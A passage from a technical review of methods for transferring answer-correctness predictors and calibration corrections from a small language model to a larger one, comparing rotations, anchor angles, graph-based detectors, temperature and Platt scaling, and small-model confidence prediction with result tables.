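Across all 300 test prompts, the total loss was smaller (0.074), but about two thirds of it came from the rotation. The prompts covered only 32 different claims, so the rotation's exact share is uncertain.

### Why a closer match can transfer worse

The researchers compared the rotation with four more flexible maps to see whether a map that reproduces the source model's activations more accurately also transfers probes better. They fitted each map on 20,000 sentences and checked it on 1,000 others. In the table, "fit" is the average cosine between the mapped activations and the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match in direction.

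| Map | Fit | AUROC, four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.65 | 0.891 |
| Rotation plus a small neural network | 0.77 | 0.868 |
| Neural network alone | 0.79 | 0.849 |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.870 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.81 | 0.875 |

The flexible maps all fit better than the rotation but transfer the predictor worse, because fit and transfer depend on different parts of the activations.

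The activations for ordinary sentences vary a lot in some directions, such as topic, and only slightly in others. In these tests, the quarter of directions with the most variation accounted for 97% of the total variation. A map fitted to reduce the average error has to be accurate in that quarter but can neglect the rest. Ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large weights, kept about 88% of the signal in the top quarter and 12% of the signal in the bottom quarter. But 20% of the true-or-false probe's squared weight lay outside the top quarter, as did 40% of the mathematics probe's.

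Suppose a probe gives equal weight to two directions, and right and wrong answers differ by one standard deviation along each. Its AUROC is Φ(1), or 0.84. If the map keeps 88% of one direction and 12% of the other, the probe hardly uses the second direction, and its AUROC drops to 0.79. A rotation makes larger errors overall, but it can't shrink one direction more than another, so it preserves the relative weights of the directions that the probe combines.

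The advantage is only 0.02 to 0.04, so the finding is more a reason not to choose a map by how well it fits than a reason to avoid regression. It also matters for interpreting Chuang and colleagues' result, because their least-squares map could have distorted the detector in this way.

A similar trade-off affects the probe. On true and false statements, one change to the training method lowered a probe's AUROC on its own model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it on other models from 0.81 to 0.82. For a probe that relied more on fine detail, extra training examples raised AUROC on its own model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered it on other models from 0.72 to 0.62. Tuning the old predictor by testing it on the old model could therefore make it worse for the new one, just as learning the small model's peculiar mistakes could.

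The choice of sentences matters more than their number. Going from 600 general sentences to 20,000 raised the AUROC over the four tasks from 0.882 to 0.891. Using at most 600 unlabelled examples from the task itself raised it to 0.902. The operator already has thousands of suitable examples in the questions customers have asked.

Still, transferring the probes saved few labels on these tasks. New probes trained on the target model matched the transferred ones with between 4 and 57 labels. The researchers recommend retraining on the new model whenever the original training texts are still available.

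### Angles to shared examples

Instead of converting one model's activations into the other's, the operator can describe both in terms that don't depend on the axes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* does this with anchors, a fixed set of examples that every model processes. It replaces an example's activations with a list of angles, one for each anchor:

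s(u, v) = arccos( u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) ),

where u holds the activations for the example and v those for the anchor.

The four answers from the two-number networks, A and B, show why this works. With answers 1 and 3 as anchors, the angles below are the same in both networks, because swapping the axes doesn't change any angle.

| Answer | Label | Angle to answer 1 | Angle to answer 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
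| 1 | right | 0.0° | 56.9° | 56.9 |
| 2 | right | 28.7° | 28.3° | −0.4 |
| 3 | wrong | 56.9° | 0.0° | −56.9 |
| 4 | wrong | 32.5° | 24.4° | −8.0 |

A probe that subtracts the angle to answer 1 from the angle to answer 3 scores both right answers higher than both wrong ones. It has an AUROC of 1 on A, and the same probe, unchanged, also has an AUROC of 1 on B.

Real networks aren't exact rotations of each other, so the angles agree only roughly. The researchers used 300 anchors and joined the activations from all layers into one list before measuring the angles, so they didn't have to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. The target model has to process the anchors once, and the anchors don't need labels.

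Their best evidence for error prediction comes from mathematics, where the labels recorded whether each model had solved the problem. The probe used activations from the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer would be right. Each of four models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, was the target in turn, and the test problems came from MATH-500.

| Probe | AUROC on MATH-500 |
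|---|---|
| Trained on the target, angles | 0.818 |
| Trained on the target, ordinary activations | 0.779 |
| Transferred, best source chosen | 0.780 |
| Transferred, average source | 0.752 |

The transferred probe lost 0.038 compared with the same kind of probe trained on the target, and it did as well as an ordinary target-trained probe. But the researchers chose the best source by testing each candidate on the other labelled models. An operator with grades for only one small model can't do that and should expect a loss closer to the average of 0.066. The researchers also didn't compare the transferred probe with a label-free score or a predictor that uses only the question, so the same questions being hard for both models may explain much of its success.

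Losses were larger when the researchers measured recall at a 10% false-alarm rate. For the mathematics task, this recall is the share of right answers that a service could release if it also released 10% of the wrong ones. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, a fall in AUROC from 0.818 to 0.780 lowers this share from 50% to 42%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no service would use, so it can make a practical loss look minor. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* found the same effect with rotated probes for harmful requests, where AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02 and recall at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 86% to 81%.

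Transfer also failed on some targets. Every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B did little better than chance at picking the true answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, although a probe trained on that model worked well. Llama-3.2-3B was the least accurate of the six models on those questions, and transfer was generally weaker to less accurate targets. This is mildly encouraging for upgrades, where the target is usually the more accurate model. However, the mathematics probes also failed on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which is larger than any of the sources. They scored 0.524, while a probe trained on that model's own labels reached about 0.785. GPT-OSS-20B sends each token through only some of its parts. The researchers suggest that this design may have contributed to the failure, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of other differences.

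The largest jump in size within a family was from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. The transferred probe scored 0.948 on MMLU exam questions, against 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one did little better than chance. The 0.948 score is impressive for so large a gap, but the probe predicted which answer option was correct before the model had answered, and it could do well just by detecting the option that the model was about to choose. That option is usually correct, since the six models in the main trivia tests chose correctly on 87% of MMLU questions with two options. Such a probe would not help on the questions that the model gets wrong.

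It isn't clear whether angles or rotations work better. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* compared them directly and found that rotations did better, with an AUROC of 0.820 against 0.712 for angles when both used logistic regression. But it took its anchors from general Wikipedia text, while the original experiments took theirs from the task itself. An example's angles to unrelated sentences may be of little use in predicting whether its answer is right.

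### Relations within a single answer

CHORD, the detector by Deng and colleagues that transferred to Llama-3.3-70B, doesn't need anchors. It compares the parts of one answer with each other. In its simplest form, it calculates a relation between every two selected tokens t and u in the same layer:

R(t, u) = exp(−|t − u| / τ) · ‖h_t − h_u‖,

where h_t and h_u are the tokens' activations and τ sets how quickly the relation fades as the tokens get further apart. Each token then becomes a node in a graph, with the relations as the weights on the connections. The method replaces each token's activations with a weighted average of the other tokens' and averages the results over the whole graph.

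A small neural network trained on these averages had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.67 on other models. This beats the near-chance results for raw activations, but perplexity, which summarizes the target's token probabilities and needs no training, scored about 0.63. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored about 0.75. So the operator would gain nothing by using relations between tokens alone.

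The full version adds relations across layers and across blocks of neighbouring numbers in the activations. Each node in its graph stands for one block at one token in one layer, and the weights on the connections are learned in training rather than set by a fixed formula. This is the version that transferred well to Llama-3.3-70B. It needs no examples from the target beforehand, but its mock targets must come from several labelled source models.

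In the main comparison, no source model was from the same family as the target, so any result for small sources and a large target reflects a difference in family as well as size. Transfer within a family could well be easier, but these experiments don't measure it.

### Detectors that ignore the order of the heads

For attention, the matching problem has a simpler form. A model's output doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer, provided the weights that combine them follow the same order, so two models can have heads that do the same job in different positions. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. It calculated every head's lookback ratio for a word that both models had wrongly written, "Sunday" in a restaurant's opening hours. The correlation between the two models' ratios, with heads matched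 by position, was 0.04. For 104 such words, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

They tried to solve this by pairing heads. For each layer of the source, their algorithm takes the target layer at the same relative depth, calculates every head's average lookback ratio, and finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total difference. It needs only a single unlabelled response. But two heads with the same average may behave quite differently from word to word, which the pairing cannot account for. Chuang and colleagues' regression used much more information, namely how the ratios varied together over many examples.

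LEMON avoids pairing. It turns an answer into a graph whose nodes are short stretches of text and whose connections carry the attention weights of every head in every layer. In the version that worked best on this task, the same small neural network processes each head's weights separately, and the detector averages the results over all heads and layers before giving a score. Because of the averaging, the order of the heads has no effect and their number can differ between models. LEMON also uses the model's probability for each token it wrote.

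Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on five models and tested it on a sixth, using answers based on supplied documents. When the sixth was Llama-2-13B, the five training models were all smaller, including Llama-2-7B.

| Detector | Llama-2-13B | Average of six targets |
|---|---|---|
| LEMON | 0.755 | 0.694 |
| Lookback ratios, heads paired | 0.542 | 0.571 |
| Lookback ratios, heads not paired | 0.539 | 0.515 |
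| Activations from one layer | 0.525 | 0.514 |
| Target's token scores, no training | 0.523 | 0.598 |

Pairing the heads helped on average but made almost no difference for Llama-2-13B. A variant of LEMON that depended on the order of the heads averaged only 0.587, so most of the improvement seems to come from ignoring the order. Without token probabilities, the average was 0.656.

LEMON's gain of 0.232 over the untrained score on Llama-2-13B is partly due to a poor baseline, which used only the raw score of each token the model wrote and was close to guessing on this target. On Mistral-7B, where the same baseline reached 0.676, LEMON's lead was only 0.009. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also report that LEMON still beat the other methods by a wide margin on the remaining five models when it was trained on only one, which is closer to the operator's situation.

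Running the detector added about 6% to the time Llama-2-13B took to write an answer, and most of that extra time went to extracting the attention weights.

### Transfer losses compared

The table lists the matching methods, with a separate row where the task or the outcome differs. None of the results covers the operator's exact case, where a predictor is trained on one small model's right and wrong answers and matched to a larger model in the same family. Two rows involve a single source model and a larger target in the same family, but one concerns passages that probably came from the smaller model, and the other concerns the correct option rather than the model's errors.

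| Method | Source | Target | What it predicts | Data needed from the target | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression between heads | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | Unsupported passages | Attention on the source's responses, no labels | 0.061 to 0.127 |
| Rotation | One of four models, 4 to 12 billion | Another of the four | Giving in to the user | Activations on 600 sentences, no labels | 0.07 |
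| Angles to anchors | Best of three models | Fourth model, 4 to 12 billion | Right or wrong solutions | Activations on 300 anchors, no labels | 0.038 |
| Angles to anchors | Best of four models, 4 to 12 billion | GPT-OSS-20B | Right or wrong solutions | Activations on 300 anchors, no labels | about 0.26 |
| Angles to anchors | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 70 billion | Correct answer option | Activations on the anchors, no labels | 0.012 |
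| CHORD | Five smaller Qwen and Ministral models | Llama-3.3-70B | Right or wrong answers | None in advance | not reported |
| LEMON | Five smaller models | Llama-2-13B | Unsupported passages | None in advance | not reported |

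## Do the predicted probabilities stay accurate when the larger model is right more often?

A transferred predictor's probabilities reflect how often the smaller model was right, so they may be too low for the larger model. When the predictor gives an answer 70%, the smaller model was right about 70% of the time, but the larger model may be right 85% of the time.

How much the accuracy of the probabilities matters depends on how the operator uses them. Sending the least certain third of answers to reviewers requires only a good ranking, but releasing every answer with at least a 75% chance of being right requires accurate probabilities. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models as graders, points out that a test of ranking can't confirm that the probabilities are accurate.

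### The three groups again

Suppose the 300 questions are split into three groups by difficulty, and a predictor is perfectly calibrated on the small model. It predicts 88% accuracy on the easiest group, 50% on the middle group and 12% on the hardest. The large model answers 97%, 82% and 38% of these groups correctly, respectively. The gaps are 9, 32 and 26 percentage points, so the ECE is about 0.22, even though the transfer loss in ranking is zero.

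At a threshold of 75%, the operator would release only the easiest group and send the other 200 answers to reviewers. But 82 of the 100 answers in the middle group are right, so that group should pass too, and half of the reviewers' work is unnecessary.

This kind of underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence, which lets wrong answers through unnoticed. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a model that chooses from a fixed list of options. In one group of its answers, the average confidence was 0.95, but only 72.2% were right. An upgrade can cause similar overconfidence on any type of question that the larger model handles worse than the smaller one.

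Probabilities also matter to an operator who keeps both models and chooses between them for each question. If the old predictor gives both models a 50% chance of being right on the middle group, the operator has no reason to pay for the larger one. Accurate probabilities would put the larger model ahead by 32 points on the middle group and only 9 on the easiest, so the operator should send it the middle group first. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) fits a separate correction for each model for this kind of choice. Each correction keeps the order of one model's scores, but it can change which model has the higher predicted probability on a given question.

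### Three repairs

The simplest corrections apply the same rule to the logit of every score. The logits for the three groups are 2, 0 and −2.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, T. A T above 1 pulls all the probabilities towards 50%, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. The middle group has a logit of 0, so it stays at 50% whatever T is, when it should be at 82%. Fitting T to the large model's graded answers in the usual way, by minimising log loss, gives about 1.47, which makes the probability more accurate for the hardest group and less accurate for the easiest.

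Changing the temperature can't lower the ECE in this example. It moves the probabilities for the easiest and hardest groups by the same amount in opposite directions, so the average confidence stays at 50%, while the large model's accuracy is 72%. The ECE can't be smaller than this 22-point gap. ActMap's probabilities had a similar problem, which is why adjusting the temperature didn't help when its base rate changed.

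Base-rate correction adds the same amount to every logit, calculated from the two models' overall accuracies:

logit(0.722) − logit(0.500) = 0.95.

A fitted offset also adds one number to every logit, but the operator finds that number by fitting the predictor's scores to the large model's graded answers. With enough graded answers, the number matches the true difference in ability, 1.5.

| | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | ECE |
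|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's actual accuracy | 97% | 82% | 38% | |
| Old probabilities, unchanged | 88% | 50% | 12% | 0.22 |
| Temperature of 1.47 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0.22 |
| Base-rate correction, +0.95 | 95% | 72% | 26% | 0.08 |
| Fitted offset, +1.5 | 97% | 82% | 38% | 0 |

Base-rate correction removes about two thirds of the error, but the middle group still falls just short of the 75% threshold. To see why it isn't enough, split the logit into two parts using Bayes' rule:

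logit P(correct | score) = logit(base rate) + ln[ P(score | right) / P(score | wrong) ].

The correction updates only the first part, so it assumes that the scores of right answers have the same distribution in both models, and that the scores of wrong answers do too. This is false in an upgrade because the large model correctly answers many hard questions that the small model failed, which raises the hardest group's share of all right answers from 8% to 18%.

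The middle group contains 50 of the small model's 150 right answers and 50 of its 150 wrong ones, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. For the large model, the group contains 82 of 217 right answers and 18 of 83 wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.74. The correction accounts for 0.95 of the total log-odds shift of 1.5 and misses the remaining 0.55, which is the natural logarithm of 1.74.

The assumption does hold when only the proportions of right and wrong answers change. This happens, for example, when a model is right only 20% of the time on a set of questions, and researchers train the predictor on equal numbers of right and wrong answers from that set. Base-rate correction is then the right correction to apply.

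The fitted offset works in both situations. When only the offset is fitted, the best value makes the average confidence equal to the share of right answers. In the example, the average confidence after base-rate correction is 64%, but the large model's accuracy is 72%. Raising the offset to 1.5 brings the average up to 72%. An operator who knows the large model's overall accuracy on the service's questions can therefore find the offset without knowing which answers are right.

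### When one number isn't enough

The offset fully corrects the predictions in the example because the large model's advantage is 1.5 on every question. With real models, the advantage varies from question to question, and the predictor may also have learned to expect mistakes that only the small model makes.

Suppose a predictor has learned those mistakes so thoroughly that it gives 95% to questions the small model got right and 5% to questions it got wrong. In the three-group example, the large model is right on 87% of the first kind of question and 57% of the second. The best offset changes the two scores to 99.7% and 45%, with an ECE of 0.12. This corrects the average, but the scores are still too far apart.

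Platt scaling adds a second number to bring them closer together:

new probability = σ(a · logit(old probability) + b).

Temperature scaling is the special case b = 0, and the offset is the special case a = 1. Here, a = 0.28 and b = 1.11 give exactly 87% and 57%. A slope a well below 1 is a warning sign, because it means that differences between the predictor's scores are much less informative about the new model than they were about the old one.

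Platt scaling with a positive slope doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't repair a poor ranking. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied it to the probabilities that seven models reported, and calibration error fell while ranking hardly changed.

The predicted probabilities can also need correcting when the two models are equally accurate. Phi-3-mini and the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model both got about 56% of the reasoning questions right, so base-rate correction would change almost nothing. But DeepSeek was right on 67% of the questions that Phi got right and 43% of those that Phi got wrong. A predictor that assigned a probability of 95% to the first group and 5% to the second would have an ECE of 0.05 on Phi and about 0.32 on DeepSeek.

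*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) compared these repairs on real data by transferring emotion classifiers from one collection of labelled texts to another. It measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The table shows how much worse the transferred classifiers scored than classifiers trained on the target collection.

| Correction | What it uses from the target | Excess Brier score |
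|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.112 |
| Estimated base rate (EM) | Unlabelled texts | 0.122 to 0.125 |
| Known base rate | How common each emotion is | 0.055 |
| Fitted offset | Labelled texts | 0.031 |
| Platt scaling | Labelled texts | 0.029 |
| Isotonic regression | Labelled texts | 0.023 |

Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a curve that can take any shape, as long as it never falls as the old score rises. The repairs rank in the same order as in the three-group example. Knowing the base rate removed about half of the excess error, and a fitted offset removed about 72%. Adding a slope to the offset helped very little on average.

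The results behind these averages vary widely between pairs of collections. For one pair, an offset cut the excess from 0.172 to 0.008. For another, an offset cut it only from 0.191 to 0.081, while isotonic regression cut it to 0.047. These classifiers were moved to new texts and new annotators rather than to a larger model, so the gains may differ in size for a model upgrade.

The EM row shows that correcting the scores without labels made the average error slightly worse. EM (expectation–maximisation) guesses the new base rate from the scores, corrects the scores with that guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. In the three-group example, it would change nothing. The predictor there uses only the difficulty of the question, so it gives the same scores whichever model answers, and their average is still 50% even though the large model is right more often. A predictor that also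 uses the answers has more information, but someone still has to grade some of the large model's answers to find out its accuracy.

### How many graded answers a correction needs

Fitting one or two numbers takes far fewer graded answers than training a new predictor. In the three-group example, after the offset is fitted to n randomly chosen graded answers, the typical ECE due to chance is about 0.3/√n. That is 0.04 with 50 answers, 0.03 with 100 and 0.015 with 400. Even with 50 answers, the typical ECE is lower than the 0.08 left by base-rate correction with perfectly known accuracies.

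Published advice is in the same range. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Li and Yang recovered most of the lost calibration with 50 labelled examples, because a model's ranking carries over to new data better than the size of its confidence does. The survey's account is second-hand and concerns a change of data, but the reasoning applies equally to a change of model. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* recommends labelling a few hundred items from the service's own traffic, with at least a few dozen for each number of answer options. The calculations take about 21 milliseconds, so labelling is nearly all the work.

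The graded answers should be a random sample of everything the service produces. Reviewers will already be grading the answers below the threshold, but the larger model's accuracy on those doesn't show how often it is right on the answers nobody checks.

If the larger model has improved a lot on arithmetic but hardly at all on dates, a single offset would be too small for arithmetic and too large for dates. An operator can fix this by using a separate offset for each kind of question, but each offset needs its own sample.

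### Temperatures tuned on a smaller model

The scores so far have come from the old predictor, which has no information about the new model's ability, but the larger model's own token probabilities tend to be higher on questions it is better at answering. Their usual fault is being too extreme, and dividing the logits by a temperature can correct this. If four answer options have logits of 4, 1, 0 and 0, the model gives the first option 92%. A temperature of 2 lowers that to 67% without changing the model's answer.

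The right temperature varies from task to task, and finding it normally requires labelled answers for each. Thermometer, the method by Shen and colleagues, predicts it from unlabelled questions instead:

1. Run the task's questions through the language model and take the last layer's activations for each one.
2. Feed each set of activations to a small neural network, which outputs one positive number.
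3. Average these numbers over the task and use the result as the temperature.

Shen and colleagues train the small network on other tasks with known answers. Training favours temperatures that lower the log loss on those tasks, with a mild penalty for very small or very large values. They trained on 56 of MMLU's 57 subjects and tested on the one left out, repeating this for every subject. They did the same with 23 tasks from BIG-bench, a broader collection.

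| ECE | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | FLAN-T5-XL 3B, MMLU | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.260 | 0.181 | 0.233 |
| One temperature, tuned on the other tasks | 0.119 | 0.093 | 0.087 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Temperature fitted on the task's own labels | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.044 |

On MMLU, Thermometer comes close to a temperature fitted with labels. But a single temperature for all tasks achieves about three quarters of that improvement for LLaMA, and does just as well on the more varied BIG-bench tasks. Thermometer needs very few unlabelled questions. Its ECE on MMLU was 0.081 when it estimated the temperature from one question and 0.078 when it used 128. It also did better than a temperature fitted on the task's own labels when the task had fewer than about 30 labels.

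Shen and colleagues reused the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's temperatures on its larger versions. They transferred only the temperature for each subject, so differences between the models' activations didn't matter. Calibration also improved when they applied temperatures from the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 to the 11-billion-parameter version and to Flan-UL2, a related 20-billion-parameter model.

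The Thermometer paper presents these results as scatter plots with one point per subject and gives no average ECE for the larger models, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. Its main comparison is with no correction, which is easy to improve on when a model is badly overconfident. In a second comparison, from 7 to 13 billion parameters and from 3 to 20 billion, Thermometer's temperatures usually transferred better than a single temperature tuned on the small model. The paper doesn't report how much worse either method was than a temperature fitted on the larger model's own labels.

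The transfer probably worked because the LLaMA-2-Chat models were all trained similarly to follow instructions, which tends to make a model overconfident. Models of different sizes in a family might not share a temperature if this training differed between them.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) shows that a temperature fitted to a model can fail after further training, even when the model stays the same size. It fitted a temperature to models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, then trained the models for five more rounds, in most cases on their own output. The table compares the original temperature with one chosen without labels, by matching the model's entropy, and one refitted on labels.

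| ECE after five rounds | Old temperature | Chosen without labels | Refitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, trained on own output | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| 1.7 billion, half reference data | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| 8 billion, trained on own output (first run) | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.084 |
| 8 billion, reference data only | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

The old temperature still worked after ordinary training on the model's own output but failed badly when the model trained on reference data. The temperature chosen without labels was within 0.005 of the refitted one in all twelve settings tested, so an operator who uses the larger model's own probabilities may be able to repair an old temperature without grading anything. However, these tests varied how a model was trained, not its size. Entropy matching would also be no better than EM at correcting an old predictor whose scores don't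 change with the model.

### Settings that depend on a network's width

*σTransfer* (Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues, 2026) carries over a setting that controls the amount of uncertainty in a network's weights. The method isn't trained on answers marked right or wrong, so it doesn't transfer an uncertainty predictor, although the phrase "uncertainty transfer from small to large networks" in the paper's subtitle suggests that it does.

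It builds on the Laplace approximation. Training produces one set of weights, but nearby sets would fit the training data almost as well. The approximation puts a bell curve around the trained weights, narrow in directions where a small change would worsen the fit and wide where it would make little difference. Averaging the network's predictions over this curve lowers its confidence on inputs where slightly different weights would give different answers.

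Along any one direction, the variance of the curve is

1 / (H + λ),

where H measures how sharply the fit worsens and λ is the prior precision, which sets how tightly the weights are held in place before the data have any say. If H is 99, raising λ from 1 to 10 lowers the variance only from 0.010 to 0.009. If H is 0, the same change lowers it from 1 to 0.1. The choice of λ therefore matters most where the data reveal least. Bergna and colleagues choose it by trying 61 values, which can take hours on a large model.

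A good λ for a small network is usually wrong for a wider one. Suppose an output adds up n activations of size 1, each multiplied by a weight with variance 1/λ. The output's variance is n/λ, so widening the network from 128 to 4,096 makes that variance 32 times larger. σTransfer divides the weights' variance by n, which keeps the output's variance at 1/λ at any width. Other layers need different factors, which also follow from the architecture. The method assumes that both networks were trained with μP, which adjusts the starting weights and learning rates so that networks of different widths learn similarly.

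Bergna and colleagues prove that the scaled prior converges to a limit as width grows, for simple networks with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of matched training steps. If the predictions and their uncertainty also converge, so does the best λ, provided the limit has a single best value. Decisions based on the uncertainty become the same in both networks, as long as the best choice is clearly better than the others. They haven't proved that the prior converges for transformers, the design behind language models, or for models that gain layers as they grow.

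Another limitation for an operator who is upgrading is that the theorems' guarantees are least informative when the larger model is right much more often than the smaller one. The theorems describe a limit in which the two networks make the same predictions, so the larger one has no knowledge that the smaller one lacks.

The test with public models goes beyond the theorems, since the larger model has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, while the smaller one has 1 billion parameters and 16 layers. On ten text-classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, Bergna and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to each model's activations and applied the Laplace approximation to the classifier. The λ selected using the smaller model matched the one selected using the larger model on seven tasks and was the neighbouring value on the other three. Using the λ from the smaller model raised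 the larger model's log loss by less than 0.0001 on average.

Ordinary models with an unscaled prior did nearly as well, with an average increase of 0.0036. On eight of the tasks, the researchers used a more careful criterion for choosing λ, and the two approaches missed the larger model's best value by the same average amount. The method clearly helped in the researchers' own smaller models, cutting the average increase in loss from 0.013 to 0.0014. In those models, width grew sixteenfold, from 128 to 2,048, and the number of layers stayed the same.

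The method saves computing time. For one task, searching on the smaller model took 40 seconds instead of 3.7 hours, but for most tasks it saved only a few seconds. The method doesn't reduce the labelling needed, because each model still needs a classifier fitted to labelled examples.

Bergna and colleagues also used the width-128 model to filter prompts for the width-2,048 model, rejecting those that didn't belong to the task, such as film reviews sent to a news classifier. The small model rejected 88% of these off-task prompts and accepted 96% of the proper ones, while the larger model's own uncertainty achieved 98% for both. Relying on the small model lowered accuracy on the answered prompts from 69% to 62%, counting every answer to an off-task prompt as an error. An unscaled prior again did almost as well, rejecting 86% of the off-task prompts and accepting 96% of the proper ones.

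Detecting prompts that don't belong to the task is different from detecting wrong answers to ordinary questions. On prompts that did belong, filtering with the small model lowered the large model's average log loss by only about 0.005. The filter rejected 4% of those prompts, so it couldn't have changed the average much, but the result isn't evidence that the small model's uncertainty identifies the large model's mistakes.

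## Is it better to train the small model on the larger model's mistakes?

A transferred predictor is trained on labels that record the small model's mistakes, and correcting its inputs or probabilities doesn't change those labels. The main alternative is to grade a sample of the larger model's answers and train on those labels. The operator can still use the 8-billion-parameter model to process each question, which takes less compute than running the larger model. A probe on the small model's activations then estimates the chance that the 70-billion-parameter model will answer correctly.

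If the predictor uses only the question, it can run before the larger model does, so the operator can send a doubtful question to a person without having the larger model answer it. But someone has to grade the larger model's answers to train this predictor, so it has to be noticeably better than a transferred one to justify the grading.

### Question embeddings from a small model

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*. They used fifteen open models to read the questions and two stronger models to answer them, across six question sets. They turned each question into an embedding, a list of numbers taken from the small model's activations, and trained a light probe to predict whether the stronger model had answered correctly, without giving the probe the answer.

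With Llama3-8B as the reader, the AUROC was 0.834 on TriviaQA and 0.643 on MMLU. The stronger model's accuracy rose by up to 17.9% when it answered only the questions that the probe scored highly. The results held when Zhu and colleagues changed how the stronger model generated its answers, the balance of right and wrong labels, and how they combined the activations.

The MMLU score is low. Xiao and colleagues reached 0.735 on MMLU from the question alone, but they adapted their reader with LoRA, and the model they judged had only 8 billion parameters. The probes were also weaker on SuperGPQA, a set of difficult questions that require more reasoning. Trivia questions often contain a sign of difficulty, such as an obscure name, but a question that needs several steps of reasoning may look much like an easier one.

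Zhu and colleagues found that the probe's performance depended more on "representational compatibility" between the reader's embeddings and the stronger model's correctness than on the reader's size alone. A simple probe can separate the questions the stronger model gets right from those it gets wrong only if the wrong ones lie in roughly the same direction in the reader's embeddings. If the stronger model mostly fails on recent events, for example, a small reader whose embeddings separate recent events from older ones would suit it better than a larger reader whose embeddings mainly separate history from geography.

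This compatibility involves the stronger model's correctness, so measuring it requires graded answers from that model. Training a probe on each candidate reader and comparing their scores on held-out questions measures how well the probes perform, rather than predicting it. The finding is therefore a good reason to try several small models, but it doesn't help an operator choose one in advance.

The probes also transferred poorly from one question set to another. Zhu and colleagues recommend them as estimators for the kind of question they were trained on, once labels from the stronger model are available. This is more cautious than the conclusion of an earlier workshop paper, *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which reported that smaller models could predict a frontier model's factual correctness "with high accuracy".

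Some of the signal doesn't require a language model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained several kinds of predictor on the graded answers of two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a probe on the model's activations before it answered had an AUROC of about 0.83, and a classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 0.76. On GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, the probe scored 0.76 to 0.78 and the word-count classifier scored only 0.54 to 0.58. A word-count classifier trained on the same labels is therefore a useful baseline for any small reader.

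### A predictor made of decision trees

*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) used a "small assessor" to predict when GPT-3 would fail at tidying data, for example when converting a date to another format. The assessor was a random forest rather than a language model, and it averaged the votes of 100 decision trees. Each tree had about 20,000 nodes, so one prediction took roughly 1,450 comparisons across all the trees. The inputs were yes-or-no features, such as whether a text contained a digit or an @ sign, plus details of the model that would answer.

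The forest was trained on results from four sizes of GPT-3 and 22 Google models. On the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, it had an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.944 for the probability GPT-3 assigned to its own answer. The gap was only 0.007 on the smallest GPT-3, so the forest fell further behind as the model grew. Using GPT-3's probability requires no labels, but it requires running the model.

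Zhou and colleagues then rejected every prompt to which the forest gave less than a 1% chance of success. This removed about a fifth of the prompts, including 46% of the failures and 226 of the 13,707 correct answers. Accuracy on the remaining prompts works out at 69%, up from 55%. GPT-3 got about 4% of the rejected prompts right, which is more than the forest's probabilities implied.

These results are probably better than an ordinary question-answering service would get. The prompts contained zero to ten worked examples. In an earlier test, the largest GPT-3 was right 56% of the time with one example and almost 90% with ten. The forest could infer the number of examples from its inputs, so much of its high AUROC may come from detecting prompts with too few examples, a cue that is missing from customers' questions.

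### Predicting where a larger model will be certain

A small model's activations can also contain information about a larger model's knowledge. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) looks at places in a text where a small model is uncertain about the next token. This uncertainty can come from missing knowledge, as after "Vänern is the largest lake in", or from having many reasonable continuations, as after "Vänern is". The paper treats a larger model's certainty as a sign that the small model is missing knowledge.

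In the main experiment, they selected tokens for which LLaMA 7B had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits. They labelled a token "certain" if the larger model's entropy was close to zero and "uncertain" if it was also between 2 and 3 bits. They left out tokens in between. They then trained linear probes on LLaMA 7B's activations to predict the label.

| AUROC by type of text | LLaMA 7B predicting 30B | LLaMA 7B predicting 65B |
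|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, as in training | 0.94 | 0.93 |
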